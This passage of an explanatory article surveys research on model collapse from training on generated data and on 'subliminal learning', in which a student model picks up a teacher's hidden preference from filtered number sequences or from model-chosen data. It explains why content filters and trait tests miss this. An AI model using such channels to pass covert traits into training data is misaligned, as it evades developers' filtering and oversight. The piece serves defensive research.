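A company training a new model probably keeps much of its old data and adds web pages written by both people and models, often without knowing which are which. Neither case in the original dispute matches this practice exactly, because neither adds new human-written data.

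*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares training on a mixture of real and synthetic data with training on a set of the same size that contains only real data. The mixture generally does worse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. This is compatible with bounded error, because a model can stop getting worse and still be less accurate than one trained on the same amount of real data. *Position* (2025), subtitled "Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think", also warns against misreading an earlier proof, which showed that a lasting share of real data is enough to prevent collapse, but not that it is necessary.

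In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analyse a more realistic mixture. They again fit a normal distribution, but they keep all the data and draw a share α of each new batch from the current model. The rest is fresh real data, and the fitting procedure cannot distinguish the two. For any fixed α below 1, the fitted distribution converges on the true one. This holds even if the real share falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough.

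Convergence can take extremely long, though. If N is the total amount of data, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to 1/N when α is below one half, as it would with only real data. Above one half, it falls in proportion to N^(−2(1−α)). This determines how much data it takes to halve the error:

| Generated share of new data | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
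|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

If no new real data arrive, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its original value. Keeping the old data prevents runaway collapse, but the model never becomes more accurate than it was at the start.

This analysis seems the most relevant of these to web data, though a language model is far more complicated than a bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on a mix of real and generated data. More real data gave better images, as the theory predicts, but when a large share of the data was generated, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard assumptions, but it also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions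 in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Generated data can also pass on a particular trait of the model that produced them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference by training on data the teacher generated that contain no mention of it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical experiment. The teacher receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. The student starts from the same model but without the instruction. The researchers remove any visible reference to the preference from the teacher's continuations and fine-tune the student on 10,000 of them. They then ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, such as what its favourite animal is.

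According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another group found it in Gemma 3. The strength varies greatly between traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students whose teachers loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students whose teachers hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%.

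The effect is most consistent when the student and teacher come from the same base model. A simplified model suggests why. Suppose a model answers a prompt x by multiplying each part of x by a weight and adding the results, written w·x. Fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights from w to w + Δ, so its answer to a number prompt differs from the base model's by Δ·x. A small training step of size η towards the teacher's answer changes the student's weights by

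η(Δ·x)x.

That step also changes the student's answer to an unrelated question z, by η(Δ·x)(x·z). If the number prompts vary equally and independently in every direction, this change averages to a positive multiple of Δ·z, which is how much the teacher's answer to z changed. The student therefore moves towards the teacher on a question that was never in the training data. Two models with different bases represent numbers and animals differently, so there is no particular reason to expect a change learned from numbers to carry over to the same animal. Real language models aren't linear, and this argument doesn't show how large the effect should be.

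Nobody has settled how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights have less to worry about. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so this explanation is hard to check for the GPT models.

### Why filtering the content is not enough

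A content filter looks for text that mentions or implies something unwanted. In these experiments, the filter has already removed every visible reference to cats, leaving an ordinary list of numbers. If each of the 10,000 continuations contains ten numbers from 0 to 999, the training set can hold about a million bits of information, and the filter removes almost none of that capacity.

The signal may be in how often certain numbers occur. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed eleven small models through their initial training. As they became better at passing on a preference for dogs, the first number in the teacher's answers became less varied. This is only a correlation, but it would explain why inspecting individual answers doesn't help. No single number is suspicious, so a reviewer would need to know how often an unbiased model picks each one.

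Testing the finished student can also miss the change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can make the student more likely to express a related preference, so a test for emerald alone might miss a shift towards similar colours. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* found that in 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers, the representations of unrelated images had moved closer to the teacher's trait. For owls and crimson, this happened whether the teacher loved the trait, hated it or only thought about it. Students of teachers that hated the trait rarely named it as their favourite, but they gave it a higher probability than the base model did.

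Transfer is most likely when the teacher and student share a base model, so a developer can lower the risk by using a teacher with a different one. This does not eliminate the risk, and it prevents the developer from using its own existing model as a convenient source of training data.

### What developers can control

Keeping generated data out of training would deal with both model collapse and subliminal learning if developers could recognise all of it. Turgeman and Tirer calculate the benefit of perfect detection in the normal-distribution model. With a million data points, 90% to 95% of them generated, using only the real points is equivalent to having about a thousand times as many independent real samples as using the unsorted mixture. The gain is limited when generated data are in the minority.

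They also note that reliable detection is still an unsolved problem. An imperfect detector could still help a lot. Suppose a detector removes 90% of generated documents and wrongly removes 5% of human ones. It would keep 90 of 900 generated documents and 95 of 100 human ones, cutting the generated share from 90% to just under half. By the formula above, halving the error would then take twice as much data instead of 32 times as much. If the original share were 99%, the same detector would reduce it to about 91%, and halving the error would still take roughly 50 times as much data.

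This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. If the human writing it wrongly rejects is mostly unusual, it removes the rare material that is lost first in model collapse. The detector also doesn't prevent subliminal learning from the 90 generated documents that remain.

*Recording the origin of data* avoids having to guess from the text whether a model wrote it. The river authority could label its bulletins as generated and name the model, so that a developer collecting them a year later could leave them out. For subliminal learning, this is more useful than a content filter because the developer can exclude everything from a suspect model without knowing which trait to look for.

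But the record has to survive copying. If a local newspaper rewrites the bulletin and drops the mark, the developer sees an ordinary article, so a missing record doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Shumailov and colleagues write that it is unclear how to track generated content at scale, and suggest that companies that build and deploy models share the necessary information. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists filtering by origin among the remedies for collapse. The case for such records still rests mostly on the value of perfect detection, but real records would be incomplete.

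A record of who wrote each document may also miss a model's influence on which documents the developer chose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called Logit-Linear Selection, in which a model with a planted preference scores existing examples and the developer trains a student model on those that best agree with that model. The selection could carry the preference even if every example were correctly recorded as human-written, so the developer would also need to record which model chose the data.

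*Holding back human data* is the defense against model collapse with the best experimental support. Keeping 10% of the original text limited the damage in the tests on OPT-125m, and keeping all the original data worked for the story-writing models. Both are cheap for a company that already has the data. But an archive from before language models became common contains nothing about later events, so the company also needs fresh human writing. Shumailov and colleagues expect this to favor companies that collected their data early.

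Some human data should stay out of training and serve as a test. A river model that no longer predicts rare floods could still score well on examples drawn from its own predictions, because those examples contain hardly any floods. Measured levels from real floods would expose the error. Testing on held-back human data lets the developer notice the collapse in time to go back to an earlier model, though it doesn't slow the collapse.
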